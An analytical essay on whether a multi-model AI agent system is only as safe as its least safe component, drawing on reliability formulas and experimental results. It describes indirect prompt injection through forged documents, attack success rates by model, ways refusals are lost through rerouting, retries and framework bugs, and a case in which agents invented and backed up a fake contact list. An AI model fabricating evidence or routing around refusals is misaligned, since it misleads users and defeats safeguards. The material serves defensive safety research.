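# Whether the least safe model sets the safety of an agent system built from several models

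## Agent systems built from several models, and the ways they fail

A language-model agent is a large language model running in a loop. The model plans a step, acts through tools such as a file reader or a web browser, takes in the result and plans again. Developers now often put several agents on one task. When at least two of those agents run on different models, the system is a mixed-model agent system, and the models are its component models. Component models usually differ in price and capability, and sometimes they come from different developers. They can also differ in safety, and it is not obvious how that affects the safety of the whole system.

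### The roles

Suppose a purchasing manager asks an AI assistant which of the company's three hundred supplier contracts can still be cancelled this year. A strong, expensive model plans the work but doesn't open any of the contracts. It sends a short brief and the files to a cheap, fast model, which reads a few thousand pages and returns one page of findings. A third model checks that page against some of the contracts, and then the strong model writes the answer.

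The orchestrator plans the task and assigns its parts to workers, the agents that carry them out. A verifier checks another agent's output before anything else uses it, and an aggregator combines other agents' reports into the final answer. One model can hold two of these roles. In the contracts example, the strong model is the orchestrator at the start and the aggregator at the end.

Names for these roles vary from paper to paper. *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (Wang and Mannby, 2026) uses "orchestrator" and "sub-agent", or "reader" for a sub-agent that searches files, and reserves "worker" for the middle link of a chain that ends in an aggregator. Other sources use "planner", "manager" or "coordinator" for the orchestrator, "executor" for the worker, and "critic" or "judge" for the verifier. *Subagents*, an OpenAI guide to the company's coding agent Codex, uses "main agent" for the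 orchestrator and "subagent" for the worker. Codex's built-in "worker" agent, which writes and repairs code, and its "explorer" agent, which reads code, are both workers in the sense used above.

*SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems, defines such a system as one in which at least two separately addressable participants can affect one another's outputs, even when all of them run on the same model. Mixed-model systems are a subset of these, and findings about five copies of one model don't automatically carry over to them.

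### Why builders mix models

Splitting a task among agents can help even when they all run the same model. According to OpenAI's guide, a long working conversation fills up with logs and notes until the model becomes less reliable, so it helps to give the work that produces them to another agent and bring back only a summary. Agents working in parallel can also finish sooner.

The best evidence on systems that mix different models comes from *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which draws on interviews with 20 teams and a survey of practitioners about 86 systems in production or pilot use. Of the surveyed systems, 59% coordinated several models, and so did half of the interviewed teams. One team sent simple subtasks to small models and kept the powerful ones for complex reasoning. Others needed a skill that their main model lacked, so they paired it with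 a speech synthesiser or a specialised chemistry model. More surprisingly, some teams keep an old model running beside its replacement because their prompts and tests were developed around the old one and a newer model can break them, so a system can end up mixing models without anyone having planned it.

The 59% figure probably overstates how common mixed-model agent systems are. In the interviews, at least, a language model plus a speech synthesiser counted as several models, and Pan and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents probably skew towards their own professional networks. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) consulted companies for *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, and found that deliberate coordination among agents was still rare in mid-2026, except in coding tools.

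Vendors promote cost most strongly as a reason to combine models. OpenAI's *The builder's guide to GPT‑5.6* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 scored 84.36% for $33.27 on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web. Three months later, the small GPT-5.6 Luna scored 84.04% for $1.33, a twenty-fifth of the price. The guide suggests that a legal-technology firm could use a smaller model to extract text from handwritten memos before the main analysis. These figures come from the seller, but the size of the gap explains why developers would be tempted. They measure accuracy on ordinary tasks and don't show how Luna would handle a forged memo.

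Builders also have reason to avoid depending on one supplier, because they can't control its prices, outages or model retirements. For safety reasons, Reid and colleagues advise organisations to audit which of their agents share a base model, because such agents share blind spots, and to consider diversifying. It is less clear how much independence diversifying provides. The same report cites an evaluation of more than 350 models in which two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

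Widely used coding agents already offer the arrangement in the contracts example. Anthropic's current documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, lists "routing tasks to faster, lower-cost models like Haiku" among the benefits of subagents. Haiku is Anthropic's small model. By default, a user-defined subagent runs on the same model as the conversation that started it. The user can set a cheaper model, and the main model can also select one when it starts the subagent. If a subagent on Haiku starts its own helpers, they run on Haiku too unless someone has specified otherwise. The built-in file-searching agent, Explore, normally uses the main model, but for subscribers and some other users it uses Opus when the main conversation runs on the stronger Fable.

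OpenAI's documentation of September 2026 describes a similar default for Codex, in which subagents inherit the main agent's model unless the user or a setting picks another. It recommends the cheaper gpt-5.6-terra for exploration, read-heavy scans and the review of large files. One sample configuration uses three different models for a code explorer, a reviewer and a documentation researcher. In May, Codex could still choose the model itself, and might favour a small one for fast scans. Wang and Mannby describe the cheaper sub-agent as the one "each product spawns by default", which is too strong given the vendors' current documentation, where a cheaper reader is mostly a recommended option. Still, both companies suggest cheaper models for exploration, which is mostly reading, and a stranger's text enters the system when an agent reads it.

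### Three kinds of failure

Take the contracts assistant again. There are at least three quite different things that "unsafe" could mean for it, and experimenters measure them differently.

The manager might ask for something the system should refuse, such as searching the files for material to blackmail a supplier with. The compliance rate measures the share of harmful requests that a model or system carries out. This is simple to count for a single model, but in a system the worker may receive only a fragment of the request, and that fragment may look harmless.

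An attack can also come through the files when the user's request is innocent. Anyone who can write to the shared drive can plant a document there. The document may contain an instruction addressed to whatever AI system reads it, which researchers call indirect prompt injection, or it may simply be false, such as a forged amendment that changes a notice period from ninety days to thirty. Refusal training is little help against the forgery, because the document contains no request to refuse. Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attack attempts in which the harmful result occurs. Wang and Mannby count only "harmful revisions," cases in which the agent answers correctly when left undisturbed but gives the attacker's answer once the forged record has reached it. Requiring a correct answer in the undisturbed case excludes mistakes the model would have made anyway, which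 matters a good deal when one of the models being compared is weak and makes many.

Finally, one of the agents may work against the task. Someone may have tampered with its model or instructions, or the system may have admitted an outsider's agent. The natural measure is how many more wrong or harmful final outputs the system produces than the same system with an honest agent in that place. Without this comparison, the count would include the ordinary errors of the other agents.

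Yang and colleagues sort adversaries in much the same way, into those who act as users, those who control outside content or services, and those who control a participating agent. They add a fourth group, those who control shared infrastructure such as the router, the common memory or the coordinator. A hijacked orchestrator belongs in this fourth group, which seems right because an orchestrator controls much more than a worker does.

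In practice these failures overlap. When a forged contract fools the worker, the worker has encountered hostile content, but the aggregator receives a confident false report through a channel it normally relies on. The aggregator may be unable to tell whether the worker was fooled or is malicious. So a successful attack at one end of the system can appear as introduced errors at the other.

These systems can also fail without an attacker. Reid and colleagues describe an episode from mid-2025 in the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents built on several companies' models share a digital environment. While four agents were organising an event, OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. In response to o3's request to look up the list, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet created an empty file with a plausible name. Every agent that later came across the file treated it as proof that the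 list existed. The four agents searched for four days, although humans repeatedly told them that there was nothing to find. Having models from different developers in the group did not stop the error.

### Weak models and unsafe models

A model's capability tier is its place in the range from small and cheap to large and strong, while its safety is its record on measures like the ones above. A small model may be safer than a large one if it was trained more thoroughly to refuse harmful requests. Tier and safety are easy to confuse because the cheap model in most mixed systems is also the one people worry about. A weak model may also attempt a harmful task and fail, which makes it safe in a sense, but this kind of safety becomes unreliable as models improve.

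Wang and Mannby's data show how far capability and safety can diverge. In a simulated setting, they had 18 models answer a two-option question about a short fictional passage. They then tried to change the answer with either a forged document or another agent's unsupported claim that the other option was right. The table shows how often six of the 18 models each abandoned their correct answer.

| Model | Swayed by a forged document | Swayed by a bare assertion |
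|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 100% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60% | 38% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 56% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8% | 51% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5% | 13% |

Two of the strongest models gave way to the forged document every time, while the much weaker Llama models hardly ever did. The order largely reverses when the pressure is a bare assertion. Over all 18 models, the rank correlation between the results for the two kinds of pressure is −0.76, so a model that resisted one tended to yield to the other. Tier is a poor guide even for one kind of pressure. The small GPT-5.4-mini never gave way to an assertion, while Google's much stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro did so 38% of the time.

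Preferring a document to hearsay is mostly what we would want from a careful reader, and it counts as a failure here only because the document was forged, so the result doesn't show that strong models are gullible. The same paper found strong models almost immune to several kinds of forgery when they searched a store of files themselves and could compare records. The figures do rule out a single safety ranking of models, so "the least safe model in the system" has no definite meaning until we specify which failure we are counting.

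Capability and safety may still go together much of the time, particularly within one developer's range. *Using GPT-6*, for instance, presents GPT-6 Astra as both OpenAI's most intelligent model and its most aligned. This makes it harder to notice when "weak" is used loosely to mean "unsafe". Wang and Mannby choose the "weakest agent" of their title by tier, and in their file-reading tests the lower-tier model was also more easily fooled, so the two words happened to refer to the same component. They would refer to different components in a system whose cheaper model was more cautious.

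### What separate tests leave open

Suppose the builder of the contracts assistant tested each of the three models separately for compliance with harmful requests and resistance to planted files, and the strong model did very well. In the planted-file test, the strong model read the files directly, but in the finished system it sees only the worker's summary of them. The test result is valid, but it applies to a setup that the finished system doesn't use.

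Reid and colleagues warn that a system can be unsafe even if every agent in it has passed its own evaluation, and they advise testing the whole system in the configuration that will be deployed. The advice is sound, but following it takes a lot of testing. Three roles and three models to choose from give 27 possible systems, and changing one line in a settings file is enough to switch from one to another. Each new model adds more combinations. Many teams also have little formal testing to build on. According to Pan and colleagues, three quarters use live comparisons or expert feedback instead of formal benchmarks.

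A rule for predicting the system's safety from its models' separate results would therefore be very useful. The system might be only as safe as its least safe model, in which case the builder would only need to look up the worst score. Its safety might fall somewhere between that of its models and change with the mix. Or a strong model in the right position might make up for a weak one, in which case the builder should spend the money on that position. Yang and colleagues suggest testing what the interaction itself contributes by removing the connection between the agents and seeing whether the failure persists, shrinks or disappears. They also caution that the same architecture can raise risk with one set of models, roles or protocols and lower it with another.

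## Weakest link, average or compensation: three claims stated exactly

"Only as safe as its least safe model" has at least three readings, and a system can satisfy one while violating the others. Distinguishing them requires fixing one kind of failure, such as adopting a false record from a planted file, and one set of attempts to cause it. Let f₁ to fₙ be the shares of those attempts on which each of the n component models fails, and F the share on which the whole system fails.

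### Readings of the weakest-link claim

On the equality reading, F equals the highest component rate. If the worst model fails on 30% of attempts, so does the system, and the better models don't change that rate.

The floor reading is more cautious. It puts F at or above the worst component's rate and leaves open how far above.

Under the repair reading, a developer can lower F only by improving the worst component, and should therefore focus effort there. This does not imply any particular level of F.

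Suppose the cheap reader in the contracts assistant is the worst model, with a 30% failure rate, and a fixed software filter blocks half of its errors before they reach any other model. If the other models add no errors, the system fails on 15% of attempts, so the equality and floor readings are both false. The repair reading can still be true, because a better planner would not lower that rate. Now suppose instead that the worst model only formats dates, which can't cause the harm in question, and the reader has a 5% failure rate. The system then fails on 5% of attempts, and improving the worst model would not lower that rate, so all three readings are false.

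If F always equalled the worst component rate, whatever the component rates were, the floor and repair readings would follow, at least until the worst model improved to the level of the next worst and both needed improvement. A single match between F and the worst rate is much weaker evidence, since the two could be equal by chance.

Wang and Mannby move between these readings, writing that the system's safety lands "near the weak reader's", that it is "bound by the weak reader", and that it "largely tracks the minimum" over the models. Their results fit the loosest wording best. They tested a system in which Claude Opus 5 directed Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code. One kind of forgery fooled Haiku alone on 12% of questions and the system on 11%. A heavier attack with five forged documents fooled Haiku alone on 76% and the system on 42%, which contradicts the floor reading.

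The strict averaging claim is that F is a weighted mean of the component rates. The loose version is only that F lies between the lowest and highest rates and changes with the mix of components. The compensation claim is that a safer component pulls F below the worst component's rate, and perhaps below the best one's, which contradicts the floor reading. A system whose F falls between the rates of its best and worst models therefore fits both loose averaging and partial compensation, and we can't tell from F alone which has happened.

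### The formulas

Engineers had much the same problem with missiles. Høyland and Rausand (1994), in *A brief history of reliability*, recount that the first ten German V-1s all failed, although the builders had tried to use high-quality parts. The mathematician Robert Lusser then worked out that when a machine needs all its components to work, its reliability is the product of the components' reliabilities. By an often-repeated account, the engineers had first assumed that the missile would be exactly as reliable as its weakest part. When that proved too optimistic, they tried the average of the parts, which was even more optimistic.

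Engineers say that such components are in series, whatever their physical layout. In terms of failure rates, and assuming that the components fail independently of one another, Lusser's law becomes:

F = 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂) … (1 − fₙ)

It fits a mixed-model system in which any one model's failure is enough for harm, for example because each agent can send files to an outsider. Components are in parallel when all of them must fail before the system does:

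F = f₁ × f₂ × … × fₙ

This would fit a payment that goes out only if every model separately approves it. Between these cases are the k-out-of-n systems, which work as long as at least k of their n components do. A majority vote among three models needs two of them to be right, and with independent failures its failure rate is:

F = f₁f₂ + f₁f₃ + f₂f₃ − 2f₁f₂f₃

Finally, a system may send each task to one model chosen at random, with probabilities w₁ to wₙ. Its rate is the weighted mean that the strict averaging claim describes:

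F = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ

The table gives F under each rule for three models that fail on 1%, 5% and 30% of attempts. It covers independent failures, nested failures (every attempt that defeats a better model also defeats the worse ones), and any pattern of overlap.

| What it takes for the system to fail | Independent failures | Nested failures | Range over all patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one model fails | 34.2% | 30% | 30% to 36% |
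| All three models fail | 0.015% | 1% | 0% to 1% |
| At least two of three fail | 1.8% | 5% | 0% to 6% |
| The one model chosen at random fails | 12% | 12% | 12% |

With the same three models, F can be anywhere from zero to 36%, and the rule for combining them matters far more than any one model's score. *Reliability Block Diagram (RDB)* shows that any "coherent" system, meaning one in which every component matters and repairing a component never makes the system worse, lies between the series and parallel arrangements of its components. Although the majority vote does no averaging, its 1.8% lies between the best and worst models, as loose averaging requires, so the measurement could easily be misread as evidence of averaging.

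Averaging the component failure rates is a poor shortcut even when the formula is right. In *Can system reliability be predicted from average component reliabilities?*, Todinov (2023) proves that averaging makes series systems look more reliable than they are and parallel systems look less reliable. In the example, the mean failure rate is 12%. With three models at that rate, a series system would fail on 31.9% of attempts, against a true 34.2%, and a parallel system would fail on 0.17%, more than eleven times the true figure. The error comes from differences between the component rates, which are large almost by design in mixed-model systems.

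### When failures overlap

Independence means that one model's failure gives no information about whether another has failed. TU Berlin's *System Reliability* stresses that this is only a modelling assumption. Components on the same power supply, for example, tend to fail together, and the standard formulas then overestimate reliability. Component models often share training data, prompts and documents, so we should expect their failures to overlap too. The warning applies to redundant systems. Where one model's failure is enough to make the system fail, overlap reduces system failures, because two models that fail on the same attempt cause one system failure instead of two. In the example, overlap lowers F from 34.2% to 30%.

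The bounds in the last column need no assumption about overlap. If any one failure suffices, the system fails whenever its worst model does, so F can't be lower than the worst rate. It also can't exceed the sum of the rates, which it reaches when no two models ever fail on the same attempt:

max fᵢ ≤ F ≤ min(1, f₁ + … + fₙ)

If all must fail, the best model must be among the failures, so F can't exceed the lowest rate:

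max(0, f₁ + … + fₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ F ≤ min fᵢ

So the floor reading is a theorem for systems in which any one model's failure is enough to make the system fail. The equality reading needs a further condition: F equals the worst model's failure rate only if no other model fails on an attempt that the worst model survives.

A real chain meets this condition. A link breaks when the load exceeds its strength, so any load that would break a strong link would also break a weaker one. The proverb would apply to language models if attacks differed only in force and models only in how much force they withstand. The opposite rankings for forged documents and bare assertions are evidence against a single scale of this kind. If an attacker can use both methods, different models may fail on different attempts, which brings F closer to the sum of the rates.

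Wang and Mannby also checked whether the system failed on the same questions as its weak reader. Haiku on its own adopted the milder forgery on 22 questions and the system on 20, but only five questions were in both groups, against about 2.4 expected by chance. Under the heavier attack on Claude Code, the overlap was 57, against 56.7 expected. For Codex, where GPT-5.6-terra read for GPT-5.6-sol, the system repeated 20 of the reader's 58 errors, against 14.2 expected. Only the Codex difference was statistically significant.

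Those comparisons come from separate runs, and across the paper's repeated measurements the same question gave a different result 13% of the time, so the overlap would have been imperfect even for a single model tested twice. Still, the chain rule can't explain the near-match between 22 and 20, at least at the level of questions, because the two totals are made up of mostly different failures.

Wrong assumptions about how failures overlap do the most damage when models vote. If the failures in the example are nested, the vote fails exactly when the middle model does, at 5%, because the worst model also fails on those attempts. A vote can also fail more often than any of its voters. Suppose three models each fail on 30% of attempts, and each pair fails together on its own separate 15%. Each model belongs to two pairs, which accounts for its 30%, but the vote fails on all three sets, or 45%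 of attempts. This arrangement is contrived, but knowing the average error rate does not rule it out.

How much the models' failures overlap has to be measured. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) treats a chosen fraction of the best model's failures as having a shared cause that defeats all the models at once, and the rest as independent. If all of the best model's failures in the example are shared, the vote's failure rate rises only from 1.8% to 2.2%, compared with 5% when failures are nested. The increase is small because the best model rarely fails. A single parameter of this kind doesn't capture the more worrying pattern, in which the two weaker models keep making the same mistake and outvote the strong one.

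But two models can both be wrong without agreeing. Tunctürk and colleagues asked models to list hazard codes for chemicals. If one of three models leaves out one code and another leaves out a different code, each omitted code still gets two votes and the final list is correct. The formula counts every pair of failures as a failed vote, so it is too pessimistic for such a task. When a question has only two possible answers, any two wrong answers agree and the formula counts correctly.

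Their other addition is a failure rate v for the voting mechanism itself. If M is the rate at which a majority of the models fails, then:

F = v + (1 − v)M

Adding models cannot bring F below v. With the example's M of 1.8% and a mechanism that fails on 5% of attempts, the system fails on 6.7%, which is worse than using the middle model alone. A language model that merges other agents' reports is a mechanism of this kind, and we have little reason to assume its v is close to zero.

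Several runs of the same model don't fail independently if they all judge the same text. Watts and Sokol, in *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, had identical checkers vote on each output and generated a new output whenever too few approved. If a checker approves a bad output with probability a, the chance that at least k of n checkers approve it is the sum, for i from k to n, of C(n, i) aⁱ(1 − a)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i checkers out of n. The simplest calculation uses one average value of a for all bad outputs. But some bad outputs look better than others and are more likely to get through, so a second calculation gave each sampled output its own approval rate.

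They tested both calculations with six checkers. On a task in which a GPT-3.5-turbo chatbot had to keep a password secret, the simple calculation predicted failures in 2.2% of approved answers and the second predicted 4.2%. The measured rate was 3.2%. On a mathematics task with GPT-4o-mini, the measured rate was 15.6%, almost exactly what the simple calculation predicted. These are old models, and the simple calculation was fairly accurate at moderate failure rates. The two calculations diverge when extrapolated to extremely low failure rates. For one failure in a trillion on the password task, the simple calculation gave a cost 41 times that of an unchecked answer, and the second gave 160 times. I would trust neither figure at that extreme. Choosing between the calculations depends on how the failures overlap, which can't be measured by testing one checker.

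### Where an improvement pays off

The repair reading has a long history in engineering. *Component/Part Application Analysis* (1977) describes how people once compared reliability to the strength of a chain, concluded that there was little point in making some links much stronger than the rest, and applied the idea to complex electronics.

The advice is nearly right for a system that fails whenever any one model fails. Improving the worst model in the example from 30% to 5% cuts F from 34.2% to 10.7%, while making the best model perfect cuts it only to 33.5%. Because the second change still reduces F, the strict claim that only the worst component matters is false unless the failures are nested.

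Perfecting the best model brings only a small gain because it had only one percentage point left to gain. Rausand, in *System Reliability Theory*, uses Birnbaum's measure, which is the change in system reliability per unit of change in one component's reliability. For two independent components in series, the measure for each is the reliability of the other, so the weaker component scores higher. Among the three models, a one-point improvement to the worst lowers F by 0.94 points, and the same improvement to the best lowers it by 0.67 points. That difference is modest, and the worst model matters so much because it has far more room to improve. Rausand cautions that the measure doesn't apply when failures are dependent.

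ReliaSoft's *About Reliability Importance* correctly makes the milder claim that the least reliable component in a series generally has the greatest effect on the system's reliability. In its example, components that are 70%, 80% and 85% reliable form a system that is 47.6% reliable. Improving the worst component by ten percentage points raises the system's reliability to 54.4%, while improving the best by ten raises it to 53.2%. If the best component were much cheaper to improve, improving it would be the better use of money.

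Under a majority vote, improving the middle model can help more than improving the worst one. Lowering the middle model's failure rate by four points, from 5% to 1%, cuts the vote's failure rate from 1.8% to 0.6%. Lowering the worst model's failure rate by four points cuts it only to 1.6%. The worst model does harm only when another model fails at the same time, so a developer gains more by making the other models less likely to fail alongside it.

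### Sum, minimum and maximum in economics

Economists arrived at similar rules by asking how individual contributions combine to produce a public good. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, observed that economists had usually assumed a sum, and set out two alternatives in which the smallest contribution determines the amount of the good (weakest link) or the largest does (best shot). Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, applied all three rules to the reliability of computer systems and called the sum "total effort".

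Varian's example is the defence of a city. If one wall's strength depends on the combined work of its builders, total effort matters. If the wall varies in height and attackers come over the lowest stretch, the weakest link matters. If there are several walls, one inside another, only the highest counts. These cases don't exactly match the weakest-link, averaging and compensation claims, because total effort is a sum, not an average. A mediocre extra builder adds to the wall while lowering the average quality of the builders.

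When contributors differ in how burdensome they find effort, Varian finds that adding contributors makes a system more reliable under total effort and less reliable under the weakest-link rule. Reliability depends on the contributor who finds effort least burdensome in the first case and most burdensome in the second, and a larger group is likely to have more extreme contributors at both ends. Adding models to a system likewise gives it more chances to include a bad one. If any one model's failure is enough for the system to fail, adding a fourth model with a 5% chance of failure raises the example's F from 34.2% to 37.5%, although that model is safer than the average of the other three.

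Much of Varian's analysis concerns incentives, and that part transfers less well to agent systems. The people in it choose how hard to work by considering what others will do, whereas a component model doesn't cut its effort to save money. The builders might, since a team that trusts its strong orchestrator has less reason to pay for a careful reader. Grossklags (2008) applied the three cases to computer security, modeling them as games between users who each decide how much to protect themselves. Cornes (2007), in *Weak Links, Good Shots*, treats the minimum and maximum as the extremes of a wider family of "weaker link" and "better shot" rules. Mixed-model systems probably fall between those extremes more often than at either one.

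### Component rates that change inside the system

All of these formulas take the component rates as given. That works for valves, because under the same operating conditions a valve is about equally reliable whichever other valves are installed. But when one language model's output becomes another's input, changing the first model changes the second's operating conditions and can change its rate.

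In a simulated chain, Wang and Mannby gave five aggregators (Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6-sol and Gemini 2.5 Flash) a worker's report without the source behind it. The aggregators made no errors in 780 trials with an honest worker, but their error rates were between 94.7% and 98.0% when the worker was under attack. Neither figure can be used as an aggregator's general failure rate, because the rate depended on the worker.

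The same thing happened in Claude Code. Under the heavier attack, Opus 5 adopted the false claim in one of 180 trials when it read the files itself. When it received Haiku's report instead, it adopted the claim in 21 of the 96 cases where the report had preserved the warning sign, which was the record's missing provenance. The reader's task also changes from choosing between two named answers when tested alone to summarizing the files for an orchestrator that writes its own brief.

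A better formula for a reader followed by an aggregator uses conditional rates. Let r be the reader's failure rate inside the system, p the share of its errors that the aggregator passes on, and q the share of correct reports that the aggregator turns into errors. Then:

F = rp + (1 − r)q

In the simulated chain, p was 751 out of 757, or 99%, and q was zero, so F was almost equal to r. This would have been true even if the reader had been the safer model, because the formula doesn't depend on which model is weaker. If the reader failed on 30% of attempts, an aggregator that caught nine in ten of those errors would reduce F to 3%. Whether a strong model compensates for a weak one therefore depends largely on p, which testing the strong model on its own doesn't measure.

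Adding more aggregators won't necessarily help. Tunctürk and colleagues point out that copies of the final agent can't mask an error they all receive from the same earlier stage. A later agent may also turn one error into a different one, which a simple count of passed-on errors would miss.

Component rates also depend on the mix of inputs. Tunctürk and colleagues divide the inputs into classes, calculate F for each class and weight the results by how often each class occurs in use. The mix affects how often models fail together. If two models fail on the same difficult tenth of inputs and nowhere else, they fail together on 10% of inputs, whereas independence would predict 1%. The mix matters even more under attack, because an attacker can send only inputs from the class with the highest failure rate.

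*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) notes that interaction can make an agent's existing failures more or less common. Yang and colleagues separate failures that interaction makes worse from those that appear only when agents or steps combine, such as harmless fragments of a prompt that together make a harmful one. In the second kind, every fᵢ can be zero while F is above zero, so each of the formulas above would wrongly predict a perfectly safe system. Collusion has no component rate to measure, because a single agent can't collude.

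## Does the most permissive model decide what the system refuses?

The weakest-link claim looks strongest when the danger lies in the user's own request. Take the purchasing manager's request for blackmail material. Suppose the strong model would refuse it and the cheap one would agree, so the system contains a model that is willing to do the job. Concluding that the system will do it takes four premises:

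1. The harmful request reaches the permissive model.
2. No other model's refusal has already ended the task.
3. The permissive model is able to do the work.
4. Nothing downstream stops the result.

If all four hold, the manager gets the material, however strict the other models are.

Whether the permissive model would comply doesn't matter if it never receives the request, as with the model that only formats dates. A worker model may also receive only a harmless-looking fragment of the request.

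A binding refusal ends the task for every agent, so the strict model decides what the system refuses. But the refusal can come too late. If the aggregator refuses to write up material that the worker has already collected, the worker's notes may still be on the shared drive.

If the permissive model can't do the work, the system tries and fails. The attempt may still count as a safety failure in the compliance rate, although the manager got nothing useful.

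A downstream check, such as a verifier or a rule that blocks certain tool calls, can catch a harmful answer before the user sees it, but it can't recall an email that the worker has already sent.

### Rerouting and binding refusals

Now suppose that the request can reach both models in full, that both are capable and that nothing checks the output. What the system refuses then depends on what happens after a refusal. Let R_A be the set of requests that model A refuses and R_B the set that model B refuses. If a refused request can always go to the other model, the system refuses only what both models refuse. If every refusal binds and both models see every request, it refuses whatever either model refuses:

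Rerouting: R_A ∩ R_B

Binding refusals: R_A ∪ R_B

Say that out of 100 harmful requests A refuses 95, B refuses 80, and 76 are on both lists.

| Who refuses | Requests | System with rerouting | System with binding refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both models | 76 | Refuses | Refuses |
| Only A | 19 | Complies | Refuses |
| Only B | 4 | Complies | Refuses |
| Neither | 1 | Complies | Complies |
| **Total refused** | | **76** | **99** |

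With rerouting, the system refuses fewer requests than B does alone. A is much stricter than B, but it accepts four requests that B refuses, and the system accepts those four when it reroutes them. With binding refusals, the system refuses more requests than A does alone.

The most permissive model, B, sets the exact refusal boundary only if A refuses everything that B refuses, in which case rerouting leaves 80 refusals. Given these two refusal rates, the overlap must be between 75 and 80, so a system that reroutes can't refuse more than B does. The overlap would be 76 if the models' refusals were independent. If compliance counts as failure, rerouting is the series arrangement and binding refusals are the parallel one. Adding a third model to a rerouting system can't increase the number of refusals, even if that model is the strictest.

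Retrying the same model can have the same effect as rerouting a request to a second one. If a model refuses a request nine times out of ten, and each attempt is independent, there is a 27% chance that it will accept at least once in three attempts. Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, observed something similar while testing coding agents under security restrictions. OpenAI's safety filter flagged 43 of their trials with GPT-5.6 Sol as possible cybersecurity risks, and the Codex agent automatically retried. In 25 of them, the model resumed and ran to the end. These were legitimate benchmark tasks, so the retries did no harm, but a harmful request that the filter caught only some of the time could get through in the same way.

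Binding refusals stop more harmful requests than rerouting does, but they also block more harmless ones, because models sometimes refuse those by mistake and one refusal is enough. If A wrongly refuses six of 100 harmless requests, B wrongly refuses three, and one request is refused by both, binding refusals block eight and rerouting blocks one. Strict models can make this problem worse. In *False Floors* (Bhatti and Vaddina, 2026), the least harmful of 44 models refused harmless requests at 1.62 times the median rate. A system that gives many agents a veto may therefore become annoying enough that someone switches the vetoes off.

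### Where agent frameworks lose refusals

Whether one agent's refusal stops the system depends largely on the software that connects the agents. Arora, Joel and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing Weak Links in Multi-Agent Systems under Adversarial Prompting*, compared five multi-agent architectures against a single agent. In three, built with Magentic-One, LangGraph and OpenAI Agents, a central orchestrator directed the workers. In the other two, built with Swarm and LangGraph, agents passed work to one another without an orchestrator.

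They used four benchmarks. RedCode contains requests to run harmful code, SafeArena contains harmful tasks on copies of real websites, and AgentHarm contains requests for harmful sequences of tool calls. Agent Security Bench (ASB) adds a malicious instruction to an otherwise harmless prompt. All the agents in the main experiment ran on GPT-4o, which OpenAI has long since superseded, so the experiment tests how a system handles refusals when all its component models are the same.

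The table gives the share of harmful tasks that each system completed in full.

| System (all on GPT-4o) | RedCode | ASB | SafeArena | AgentHarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 62.5% | 81.5% | 46.0% | 57.3% |
| Magentic-One, centralised | 83.7% | 92.5% | 33.6% | 29.0% |
| LangGraph, centralised | 52.8% | 75.6% | 16.8% | 19.0% |
| OpenAI Agents, centralised | 69.8% | 70.7% | – | – |
| Swarm, decentralised | 73.0% | 99.0% | 15.9% | 65.9% |
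| LangGraph, decentralised | 24.5% | 84.0% | 17.6% | 27.6% |

Arora and colleagues give no SafeArena result for OpenAI Agents, and their AgentHarm percentages for it add up to 113%, so the table has no figures for OpenAI Agents on either benchmark.

When every agent runs on the same model, none is more permissive than the others. If the most permissive model determined what the system refuses, a system built this way should refuse about as often as a single agent. On AgentHarm, the single agent refused 40% of tasks, counting refusals partway through, while Swarm refused 24% and centralised LangGraph refused 80%. The connections between the agents, and the prompts that come with them, lowered the refusal rate in Swarm and raised it in LangGraph.

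A system can refuse fewer harmful tasks than a single agent and still complete fewer of them. On RedCode, centralised LangGraph refused only 12% of tasks, against 28% for the single agent, yet it completed fewer. It attempted another 35% and got them wrong. LangGraph therefore looks safer than the single agent when measured by completed harm, despite its higher compliance rate. A more capable model in the same framework might complete more of the tasks and remove that advantage.

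Arora and colleagues devised a decision tree called DHARMA to find out where refusals occurred and what happened to them. GPT-4.1 uses the tree to sort the log of each run into one of seven classes. The tree covers the planner first and then the workers, which the paper calls sub-agents. Three of the results show how differently systems can behave.

| DHARMA class | What happened | OpenAI Agents on ASB | Magentic-One on SafeArena | LangGraph on SafeArena |
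|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner-Stop | The planner refused and the task ended | 14.3% | 3.1% | 52.4% |
| Planner-Ignored | The planner refused or warned, and the task went on | 43.6% | 0% | – |
| Planner-Failed | The planner neither refused nor made a valid plan, and the task went on | – | – | 1.2% |
| Sub-Agent-Stop | A worker refused and the task ended | 4.6% | 30.5% | 15.6% |
| Sub-Agent-Ignored | A worker refused or warned, and the task went on | 0.3% | – | 0.4% |
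| Unmitigated Execution | No agent refused | 35.2% | 66.4% | 30.4% |
| Error | The run broke down | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |

In the OpenAI Agents system, a separate planner writes a plan and an orchestrator hands out the work. On ASB, the planner refused or warned in 58% of runs, and the system carried on in three quarters of those. In one log, the planner's apology that it couldn't help appeared where the plan should have been, and the tool-using worker did the task anyway. The software had treated the refusal as an empty plan. The task was to audit author profiles for a conference, so not every ignored refusal let through something terrible, but the system would presumably have ignored a refusal of a more harmful task in the same way.

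Magentic-One had a related fault. Its framework had no instruction to halt when the planner refused, so it called the workers anyway. On AgentHarm the workers usually refused too, and 52% of runs ended at that point. They did so because they ran on the same model as the planner and tended to recognise the same harms. In a mixed system with a more permissive worker, the framework would still continue after the planner refused, and the worker might not refuse.

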